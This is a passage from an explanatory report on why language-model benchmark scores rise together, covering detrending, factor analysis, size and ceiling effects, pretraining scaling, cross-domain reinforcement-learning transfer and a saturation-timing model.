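The fall from 90% to 77% also understates how much dates matter, because the 77% is a share of a smaller total. Detrending had already removed 47–72% of the variance in each benchmark, so the remaining component covers only about a fifth to two fifths of the original variance. Dates also account for about three quarters of the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. After detrending, their scores correlate at 0.47, the weakest of the ten pairs. This adds about 0.18 to the 0.58 from dates, which implies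 a raw correlation of roughly 0.76.

Newer models beating older ones accounts for most, but not all, of the agreement on this pair. A model that did better on one benchmark than expected for its date usually did better than expected on the others too. Dates can't easily explain that, unless the straight lines fitted the scores badly. If scores on all five benchmarks followed a similar curve over time, a straight line would leave similar errors on each, and these errors would look like shared ability.

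Zhu tested the same objection on newer models, using a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. Release date explained about half of the variance in the leading factor. In a three-factor version, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared across benchmarks, and 59.6% after Zhu removed the effect of date. This drop of 14.9 points was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance for a large effect. Its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. When Zhu included only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points. The size of the date effect is uncertain, but parallel analysis still retained one factor after the adjustment.

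The agreement in Ilić and Gignac's data is also hard to explain by newer models beating older ones. The average correlation was 0.73, even though half of the models had been on the leaderboard for less than about five months. But the models differed greatly in size, and larger models beating smaller ones could also produce agreement.

Removing the effect of date also removes real progress. Models improve over time because developers find better methods and use more computing power, and some of those improvements may help on every test at once. A detrended correlation shows how closely benchmark scores agree among models of the same age, but it can't show whether one cause or many lay behind the improvement over the years.

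### Did benchmarks agree less after 2024?

Another way to limit the effect of dates is to compare only models from the same period. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does this with MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, grouping the models by the main methods developers were using at the time.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
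| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The "fall" in the paper's title is the decline across the last three shares, from 92% to 80% to 64%. Krakauer suggests that all developers were making larger models in much the same way until early 2024, then began to specialise. In the last period, some models reasoned at length before answering, while others relied more on what they had learned in training.

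The last period has only four models, which is too few to support any conclusion. Four unrelated benchmarks scored on four models would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, close to the observed 64%. A single correlation of 0.43 among four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer says the result for this period is only descriptive and that parallel analysis can't be applied to it.

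The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, eight in the earlier period and seven in the later one. Krakauer considers it real, partly because adding GPQA Diamond gives a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, and partly because the models within each period are close in age. But the earlier period lasts thirteen months and the later one six, so differences in release date could have raised the 92% more than the 80%.

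A smaller spread of ability can have the same effect. Suppose overall strength accounts for 90% of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, so that they correlate at 0.90. In a group of models whose overall strength has half the standard deviation, with everything else varying as before, the variance due to strength falls to a quarter, from 0.90 to 0.225, and the correlation becomes 0.225/(0.225 + 0.10) = 0.69. This drop is larger than the one between the two periods, even though no model in the example specialised in anything.

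When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, keeping the earlier ones, the first component on these four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout. On the set with GPQA Diamond, adding DeepSeek V3 turned the component by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer calls a "great rotation". But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the weights barely changed.

### What remains after removing the first component

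Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks' scores, and two pairs of tests still went together. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which both require long chains of reasoning, correlated at 0.59. GSM8K and HumanEval, which rely more on carrying out routine steps, correlated at 0.53. MMLU fitted neither pair. The most negative correlation, −0.80, was between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

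Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. If the first component weights all benchmarks equally, what remains for each model after removing it must add up to zero across the benchmarks, so a high value on one forces lower values on others. With five benchmarks, the average correlation then has to be about −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found. He interprets the negative correlations as a trade-off, in which models gain one skill partly at the expense of another, but the arithmetic produces them whether or not there is a trade-off.

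The detrended scores don't have this problem, because Krakauer subtracted only the effect of date from them. They show the same two pairs, with correlations of 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval and 0.86 for MATH and GPQA Diamond. The other correlations are weaker, but all of them are positive. In these data, models that are unusually good at routine steps for their age also tend to be good at hard reasoning.

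The groups may not be stable either. With the first component removed, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the earlier of the two middle periods to 0.13 in the later one. Each value comes from seven models, so the change could be chance. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond barely changed, from −0.74 to −0.77.

### Model size, missing scores, copies and ceilings

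Differences in model size can make scores agree, just as differences in release date can, because larger models tend to do better at most things. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated with size at 0.54. If two tests each correlated with size that strongly and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.54², or about 0.29. The actual average correlation between tests was 0.73, so differences in size explain only part of the agreement.

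Ryan Kearns removed the effect of model size more directly in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). According to Zhu's summary, this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks on a leaderboard of open models from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises reliably with size, while most of the factors for single benchmarks do not. The factor for an instruction-following test depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Researchers can't repeat these checks on most leading models because companies no longer publish model sizes.

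Missing scores are a problem for almost every study of this kind. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the possible scores existed. After they dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, they still had only 23.3% of the possible scores for those that remained.

Using only the parts of a table with no missing scores avoids guessing but leaves little data. The largest complete blocks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table had 42 models for four benchmarks, 11 models for seven, and six models for thirteen. The first component explained between 78% and 90% of the variance in the blocks they examined, though the thirteen-benchmark block, with only six models, is weak evidence about models in general.

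The alternative is to impute the missing scores, meaning estimate them from the others. This can be circular, because if a researcher fills the gaps by assuming that two factors produce all scores, the completed table will have two factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked for this by hiding known scores and predicting them, with a typical error of 4.6 points. They also predicted scores for 27 newer models, learning the pattern only from data that predated each one. Given five of a new model's scores, the typical error was 4.8 points. In the scores that developers and testers had reported, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the main component. The agreement is therefore not just a product of the imputation.

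Near-duplicate models make a sample look larger than it is, and so make results look more certain than they are. Anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and submit it to a leaderboard under a new name. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries and cut them to 591 by comparing scores, names and sizes. Their results were similar with 2,415 and 1,599 models, so copies had not created the general factor. Copies don't always make benchmarks look more alike. In Zhu's data, where the copies were the same model at different reasoning settings, removing them raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%.

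Benchmarks usually appear to agree less than they do when models score near the maximum. If most models score between 92% and 96% on a test, a few faulty questions or other small accidents can decide their order, which lowers the test's correlation with other benchmarks. The same happens when a test is so hard that many models score near the bottom. For example, half of the models Ilić and Gignac studied scored below 9% on GSM8K.

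Researchers can reduce the problem by stretching the ends of the scale. Zeng and Papailiopoulos replace a score s with log(s/(100 − s)), which makes a rise from 90% to 95% count almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. When Zhu applied a similar transformation, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. But no transformation can recover differences between models that a saturated test did not measure.

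*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports an unusually low correlation, 0.04, between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A ceiling on HumanEval scores may explain this. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, when leading models already scored around 90% on HumanEval, so the few models with both scores had little room to differ on the programming test. Krakauer instead takes the low correlation as a sign that programming and difficult knowledge questions are nearly independent. But in Haznitrama and colleagues' data on 156 models, the loadings of MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, imply a correlation of 0.76.

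## Why do scores on unrelated tests rise together?

Scores on unrelated tests rise together partly because pretraining improves many skills at once, and partly because developers then train the same model on many kinds of task. The evidence that pretraining improves many skills at once is strongest for small open models, because researchers can give them all identical extra training and see which differences remain. Outside researchers can't do this with most of the leading models, so it is much less certain how much each cause contributes to those models' scores.

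### How predicting text improves many skills

During pretraining, a language model processes a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. (Models predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the word that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is two bits for a probability of 1/4 and one bit for a probability of 1/2. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss over the whole collection of text.

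That collection covers almost everything people write about, so very different skills all lower the same average. A model that can add times will better predict what follows "The train leaves at 3:40 and takes 50 minutes, so it arrives at", and one that can follow an argument will better predict the last line of a proof. Ryan Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that internet text records the results of political argument, mathematical reasoning and historical recall, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at imitating those results.

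Developers can lower the loss quite predictably by using more computing power. Training a model with N parameters on D pieces of text takes about 6 × N × D calculations. Meta's open model Llama 2 had a version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion pieces of text, which took about 8.4 × 10²² calculations. Each tenfold increase in computing power tends to cut the reducible part of the loss by about the same fraction, if the model and its training data grow in the right proportions. Kearns finds that the computing power behind influential models has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since 2017, compared with every five years before.

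A lower average loss doesn't guarantee a higher score on every test. A model could lower its average by getting better at common kinds of text while staying just as bad at rare ones. So researchers had to check whether test scores rise with computing power.

### From computing power to benchmark scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) checked this on 77 pretrained models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. Their main analysis excluded models that had been further trained to follow instructions. They used eight standard benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

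They assumed that a model's scores depend on a short list of capabilities, S, and that computing power, C, determines those capabilities within each family:

S = θ log C + ν

The values of θ and ν belong to the family. They describe how efficiently its training turns computing power into each capability, so a family trained mostly on code can have a different θ from one trained mostly on web pages. The capabilities then determine the model's error, B, on each standard benchmark through a weighted sum, where the weights γ are the same for every family:

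B = γ · S

Because this relation is a weighted sum, Ruan and colleagues could estimate S from the scores using principal component analysis. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power, which explained more than 90% of the component's variance.

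The last equation links the capabilities to the error rate, E, on some other, usually harder, task:

log(E / (1 − E)) = β · S + α

This produces an S-shaped curve. Scores stay low at first, climb quickly in the middle and flatten near the top. Suppose a new model's improved capabilities raise the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on each of three tests. A score of 5% becomes 12.5%, a score of 50% becomes 73%, and a score of 90% becomes 96%. The same improvement adds between 6 and 23 points, so uneven gains in a release table are not evidence of separate causes.

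Ruan and colleagues fitted these curves to 47 models that had used no more computing power than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were accurate even for some tasks on which small models had seemed to make no progress, such as unscrambling words. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models that September. In a separate test, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, which require a model to take many actions in a row. They used only weaker models' results on those tasks and the scores of all the models, including GPT-4, on simple benchmarks.

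Kearns objects that the first component in this kind of analysis mostly reflects model size, and so is a poor measure of what a model can do. That is a real problem for measuring capabilities, but it matters less for explaining why scores rise together, because if the component does reflect size, then size is the shared cause. It is still unclear what improves with size, which could be one broad ability or many separate skills.

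### One ability or many?

Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores, describes two worlds that could produce this pattern. In the "deep" world (the shared-ability explanation), a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world (the train-for-everything explanation), models have many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want all of the abilities.

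The history of pretraining is the best argument for a shared ability. Models trained to predict the next word in barely curated web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another, including tasks nobody had in mind during training. The successful forecasts of GPT-4's skill at agent tasks from scores on simple knowledge and programming tests also fit this explanation well. If agent skill had needed separate work, there would be little reason to expect those scores to predict it.

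The best argument for the train-for-everything explanation is how developers spend their money. They are investing heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. In these environments, a model attempts tasks in a simulated workplace or computer system and receives scores. A company that could raise every ability at once would have much less reason to buy data one industry at a time. Burnham considers this stronger evidence than anything in the benchmark scores, but points out that the specialised data might turn out to help with everything.

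Scores on different tests would be highly correlated whether learning for one test helps with the others or developers pay to improve each ability separately. Suppose three developers are working on ten abilities that have nothing in common, and each ability improves only with money spent on it. The developers have budgets of 100, 50 and 20, and each divides its budget equally among the ten. The richest developer's model will come first on all ten tests and the poorest developer's model last, so the ranking is the same on every test. If the budgets grow every year, all ten scores also rise together over time.

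The two explanations predict different results when the training changes. If a developer stopped working on one ability, its score should keep rising with the others under the deep explanation, but stall under the contingent one. Larger tables of scores like those in the last section can't show which explanation is right.

### A common factor without a common cause

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, caused this pattern. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without *g*.

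In Thomson's account, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 elements and each test uses 70 at random. Two tests will share 49 elements on average. If each element varies equally between people, the correlation between the two tests is 49/70, or 0.70. In this model, overlap produces the correlation without any general ability, and the result is close to the typical correlation between AI benchmarks.

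Mutualism, a more recent alternative, holds that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more explanations, so their reasoning improves faster, and better reasoning helps them work out what new words mean. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* describes a test of this idea on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a general factor did.

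Neither alternative has been established. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports that a hundred years of research has produced no agreement on where *g* comes from, and it also describes two problems with Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with the general factor, although they should draw on few elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should share most of their elements, yet scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. All three explanations may be partly right.

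Factor analysis alone can't show why scores rise together. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes a warning from van Bork and colleagues that any data in which all the correlations are positive will support a general-factor model, whether or not such a factor exists. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer applies the same caution to language models, whose scores might rise together because the models share a way of drawing inferences, or only because they all learned from much the same internet text.

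Thomson's theory and mutualism both fall between Burnham's two worlds. Tests of law, chemistry and programming might share elements such as reading instructions closely, keeping track of earlier steps and checking an answer before giving it. Or training on code might make a model better at learning mathematics. In either case, work on one kind of task would help with some others, by an amount that depends on the pair of tasks.

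### What sets Claude models apart

If developers with different priorities produce models with different strengths, scores must depend partly on what each developer works on. Burnham looked for such differences in Epoch AI's data, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The main weights were fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

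The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. Its largest positive weights were on tests of office work and computer use, led by The Agent Company (0.42) and OSUniverse (0.37). Its negative weights were on two tests that involve images or video and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham at first read this as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision" and perhaps also at mathematics. A colleague said the pattern described Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest values on the component were all versions of Claude, and Burnham named it "Claudiness".

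The component describes a model's strengths relative to its own general level, so a high value doesn't mean that a model is better at office work than its rivals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is near the top, while GPT-5, from 2025, is at the bottom. The five models at the bottom all come from OpenAI, so the component could equally well describe how OpenAI's models differ from others.

Burnham takes this as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and other agent work, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Besides being of borderline significance, the evidence is weak because many scores were missing. Burnham filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which could make models from one company look more alike than they are. The pattern does fit other data, though. The second factor that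 Zeng and Papailiopoulos found also separated coding from competition mathematics, as did one of the splits Krakauer found after removing the first component.

### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much their developers prepared them for particular kinds of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination because the model isn't trained on the actual test questions. Pretraining might include thousands of other multiple-choice questions, or the developer might choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

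"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, dividing them at November 2023, around when developers began to report training on material that resembled benchmark tasks. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on the arithmetic test GSM8K. After every model was fine-tuned on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, the gap shrank to half a point on each test. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on much similar material.

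A second experiment suggests how this kind of preparation can raise several scores at once. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones when the test measured the probability a model assigned to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with lettered options, the newer models outscored the older ones by about as much as on MMLU. They had become better at multiple-choice questions in general. Training for one format can therefore raise scores in science, common sense and law together, which will look like a rise in general ability.

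In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) studied how agreement between benchmarks changes when every model gets the same preparation. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters each, and 24 benchmarks that came with their own training questions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on its benchmark. They call a model's performance after this fine-tuning its potential, as opposed to its performance as released.

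They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all possible pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The five models from the last section finished first to fifth in mathematics and second, first, third, fifth and fourth in coding. They form ten pairs, and the two tests order two of them differently, so τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The rank correlation for the same results was 0.8, and τ is usually lower than the correlations in the last section even when the agreement is the same.

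Before the extra training, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks on average ranked about 76% of the pairs of models in the same order. Afterwards τ averaged 0.76, which corresponds to about 88% of the pairs. τ rose for 274 of the 276 combinations of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% when Zhang and colleagues looked only at Alibaba's Qwen models. Benchmarks from different fields then agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same field.

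After identical practice, the models still differed, and in much the same order on every test. That is hard to explain in a purely contingent world, where models differ only in how much work their developers put into each ability. Identical practice should then have removed most of the differences and left the rankings close to random. But the results don't perfectly fit the deep world either, where one ability governs the scores. In that case, scores on different benchmarks should have correlated strongly before the practice, and they didn't.

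Zhang and colleagues also found a more direct link to pretraining. They measured how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific papers, all written after the models came out. Their measure was perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave a guesser as uncertain as the model. For models with only pretraining, perplexity before any practice predicted the rankings after practice with an average τ of 0.78. For models with instruction training, the average τ was only 0.51, because instruction training tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text but better at tests. Among models with public training details, the first component after practice also rose with the computing power used in pretraining.

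Some of the agreement comes from differences in size, since the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Leading models are closer to each other in ability, so rankings of their potential might agree less across benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice, and none of the 24 involved long projects or the use of software. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve with practice.

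*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended the method to harder mathematics and replaced the practice questions with two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round used a single question with a known answer. The second used the test questions without their answers, and rewarded the model for giving its most frequent answer across many attempts. Other researchers had tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for reasoning. Before this training, those versions led the original by an average of 27 points in published results, but the gap nearly vanished afterwards.

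Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their method is itself a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may instead have taught the original model the same skills more quickly. In either case, the original model needed little extra training to do most of what the tuned models could. The exception was a model trained on written solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which kept a consistent lead over the original.

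### Does reinforcement learning in one domain help in others?

Training a model on one subject and testing it on another is the most direct way to tell the explanations apart. Researchers ran many such experiments in 2026, mostly on small models, and the results depended heavily on which two subjects they paired.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 problems from a single field, then tested it on four fields. In the logic problems, the model has to work out who is lying and who is telling the truth. The puzzles are of 36 types. The table gives the change in score from the start of training to the end, in percentage points.

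| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any subject improved the model's scores in mathematics, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics itself. Scores on logic and puzzles rose greatly only when the model trained on those problems directly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics during pretraining, so any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability, but that it had seen few problems like the logic and puzzle ones.

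The science results need more caution than the paper gives them. GPQA, the test used, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. The model started at about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer the grader could read. It scored 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, both still below chance. Those gains probably come from learning to give readable answers, so they are weak evidence of better scientific reasoning. The gains in mathematics could have a similar source. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training small models on ordinary chat requests, with another model judging the replies, improved their mathematics and code nearly as much as training them on mathematics did.

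Training a model in one field can also lower its scores in another. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they reversed the order, it scored 40.8% in science. Training on a mix of mathematics, science and logic gave 40.0% in science and raised the logic score from 88% to 95%, but lowered the mathematics score by about two points. Developers who want a model that is good at everything may therefore have to keep training it on everything, even if the subjects have a lot in common.

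Training on one subject can raise or lower scores on other tests, depending on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding scores but not all its other scores. Gemma had already had instruction training and Qwen had not, which may explain the contrast as much as the difference in model family does.

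Cheng and colleagues explain these results by the strategies that models use. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches, and the trained model used one of them, a binary search, in all 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that worked in training more likely everywhere. That helps on another subject if the same strategies work there, and hurts if it makes the strategies that subject needs less likely. This is close to Thomson's account, with strategies as the elements that different tests share.

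Researchers have not even settled which subjects transfer best. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated the minimum accuracy that theory could guarantee after training in one field and testing in another. By this measure, mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, and writing database queries was the most isolated skill. Mathematics was also the hardest subject to improve by training on something else, whereas Yang and colleagues had found it the easiest.

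Transfer looks more dependable between tasks that require similar ways of working. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, including some that connected it to the test through unfamiliar software. Its score on DeepSWE, which involves adding features to existing projects, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, where a task can take hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1.

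The original model had mostly failed by a small margin. On DeepSWE, its typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After training, it was less likely to forget a requirement, break something that already worked, or test only the cases it had thought of. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned how to finish work, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the scale of the leading models, but all its benchmarks involve coding or command-line work.

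An earlier experiment from the same company, Surge AI, showed gains on tasks that were less similar to the training tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 tasks with spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages, none of them software engineering. The model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and it ran a formal test of its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%. It gained 2.8 points on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, which is only two or three tasks.

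The experiment can't show that reinforcement learning caused these gains. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6, and may have picked up good habits from those. The experiment also included only one training run. Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that such data has wide benefits.

Two other experiments fit the idea that habits carry over better than subject knowledge. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on mathematical proofs with a textbook improved a model's results on a web-research test, but only when the model had to learn from the book for itself. Models given a fixed selection of passages scored lower than before training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer's command line would respond to an agent's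 actions. The model's predictions improved by 14.2 points for the command line, and by 11.5 points for software projects and 11.8 for web search, neither of which was included in that stage of training. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model was probably using knowledge it already had.

### Shared potential and trained profiles

The simplest explanation that fits these results is that pretraining and later training have different effects. Pretraining on more text with more computing power raises what a model could do on almost any test, given a little practice. Later training determines how much of that ability the released model shows, and on which tests. It can also add skills that pretraining barely touched, as it did for the logic problems. This would explain why models rank in much the same order overall while Claude models have a recognisable pattern of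 scores.

On this account, Burnham's two worlds are both partly real, and their relative importance can change. When most progress came from larger pretraining runs, every score could rise with little work on any particular benchmark. A growing share of progress now comes from later training. The experiments show that its benefits spread to related tasks but shrink on less related ones, where performance can even get worse. The leading models' scores could still rise together, but more of that pattern would come from developers working on all the tasks at once.

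Nobody has shown how far the account holds for those models. The practice experiment stopped at 14 billion parameters, and it can't easily include models whose developers don't allow outside fine-tuning. Many newer benchmarks also have no training questions to practise on. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments used a few thousand problems and modest-sized models, and transfer might be broader with far more varied training. The two stages are also hard to separate, because some developers include instruction data in pretraining or choose their pretraining text by its effect on benchmark scores. What looks like general potential may therefore already contain preparation for particular tests.

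Burnham suggests testing frontier models with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has prepared for. If scores on it still rose with general capability, that would favour the view that a shared underlying ability makes scores on unrelated tests rise together. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual, because companies don't disclose what they train their models on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

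The answer affects how long scores can keep rising together. A developer who can raise one shared ability also improves scores on new tests, including tests that don't exist yet, without paying for each gain separately. In the contingent world, every gain has to be paid for, and skills that nobody pays for would lag. Burnham expects broad improvement to continue even then, but only while growth and investment let developers keep buying the necessary data and computing power.

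## Would correlated progress by itself make benchmarks saturate sooner?

Correlated progress by itself does not make benchmarks saturate sooner on average. If the same models improve on ten benchmarks at once, the ten tend to saturate closer together, but their average time to saturation stays the same unless models improve faster, new tests start closer to their ceilings, or the tasks in each test are more alike in difficulty. General models can cause the first two of these changes, so it is easy to mistake them for effects of the correlation.

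### Distance divided by speed

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's latent capability, a single number for its overall ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how fast the score climbs as capability passes the difficulty. A benchmark has a steep slope if its tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do some of them needs only a little more capability to do nearly all. Near the middle of the curve, an extra 0.1 of capability adds about 10 percentage points if α is 4, but only 2.5 if α is 1.

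Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one unit is roughly the gap between them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't describe everything a model does, but using one makes the saturation interval easy to calculate.

Let saturation mean a score of 90%. The equation gives 0.9 when e^(−α(C − D)) = 1/9, so α(C − D) must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Rearranging gives the capability at which a model reaches 90%:

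C = D + 2.2/α

If the best model has capability C₀ when the benchmark comes out, and the frontier then gains g units a year, the interval is the remaining distance divided by the speed:

interval = (D − C₀ + 2.2/α) / g

On an illustrative benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty 0.3 above the frontier, the best model would score about 23% on the day of release. To reach 90%, capability would have to rise by 0.3 + 2.2/4 = 0.85 units. In Ho and colleagues' data, the frontier gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. The best score would reach 90% in 2.4 years at the slower rate and 1.2 years at the faster one.

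The best model's score on the day of release matters as much as the speed of improvement. The table keeps the slope at 4 and changes only that starting score.

| Best score at release | Distance to 90% | Years at 0.352 a year | Years at 0.689 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.70 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 1.29 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 23% | 0.85 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

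The slope also has a large effect. With a slope of 2 and the same starting score of 23%, the distance doubles to 1.7 units, and so does the interval. Epoch AI, which publishes an index based on the same equation, likewise expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly.

Faulty questions lengthen the interval if the threshold stays at 90%. Suppose they limit scores on the illustrative benchmark to 92% in practice. A model then needs about 98% of the achievable marks to score 90%, and the distance grows from 0.85 to 1.25 units. At the faster rate, that adds about seven months.

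The formula has no term for how strongly a benchmark correlates with others. It makes every benchmark depend on the same C, so all of them rank AI models in the same order, however fast the frontier moves.

A shared ability also does not make tests saturate at the same time. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on the school arithmetic test GSM8K in March 2023 but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a much harder school competition. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME but only 27% on FrontierMath's first three tiers. Better models do better on all three mathematics tests, but the tests differ so much in difficulty that models passed 90% on the first two 29 months apart.

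### Ten tests, together or apart

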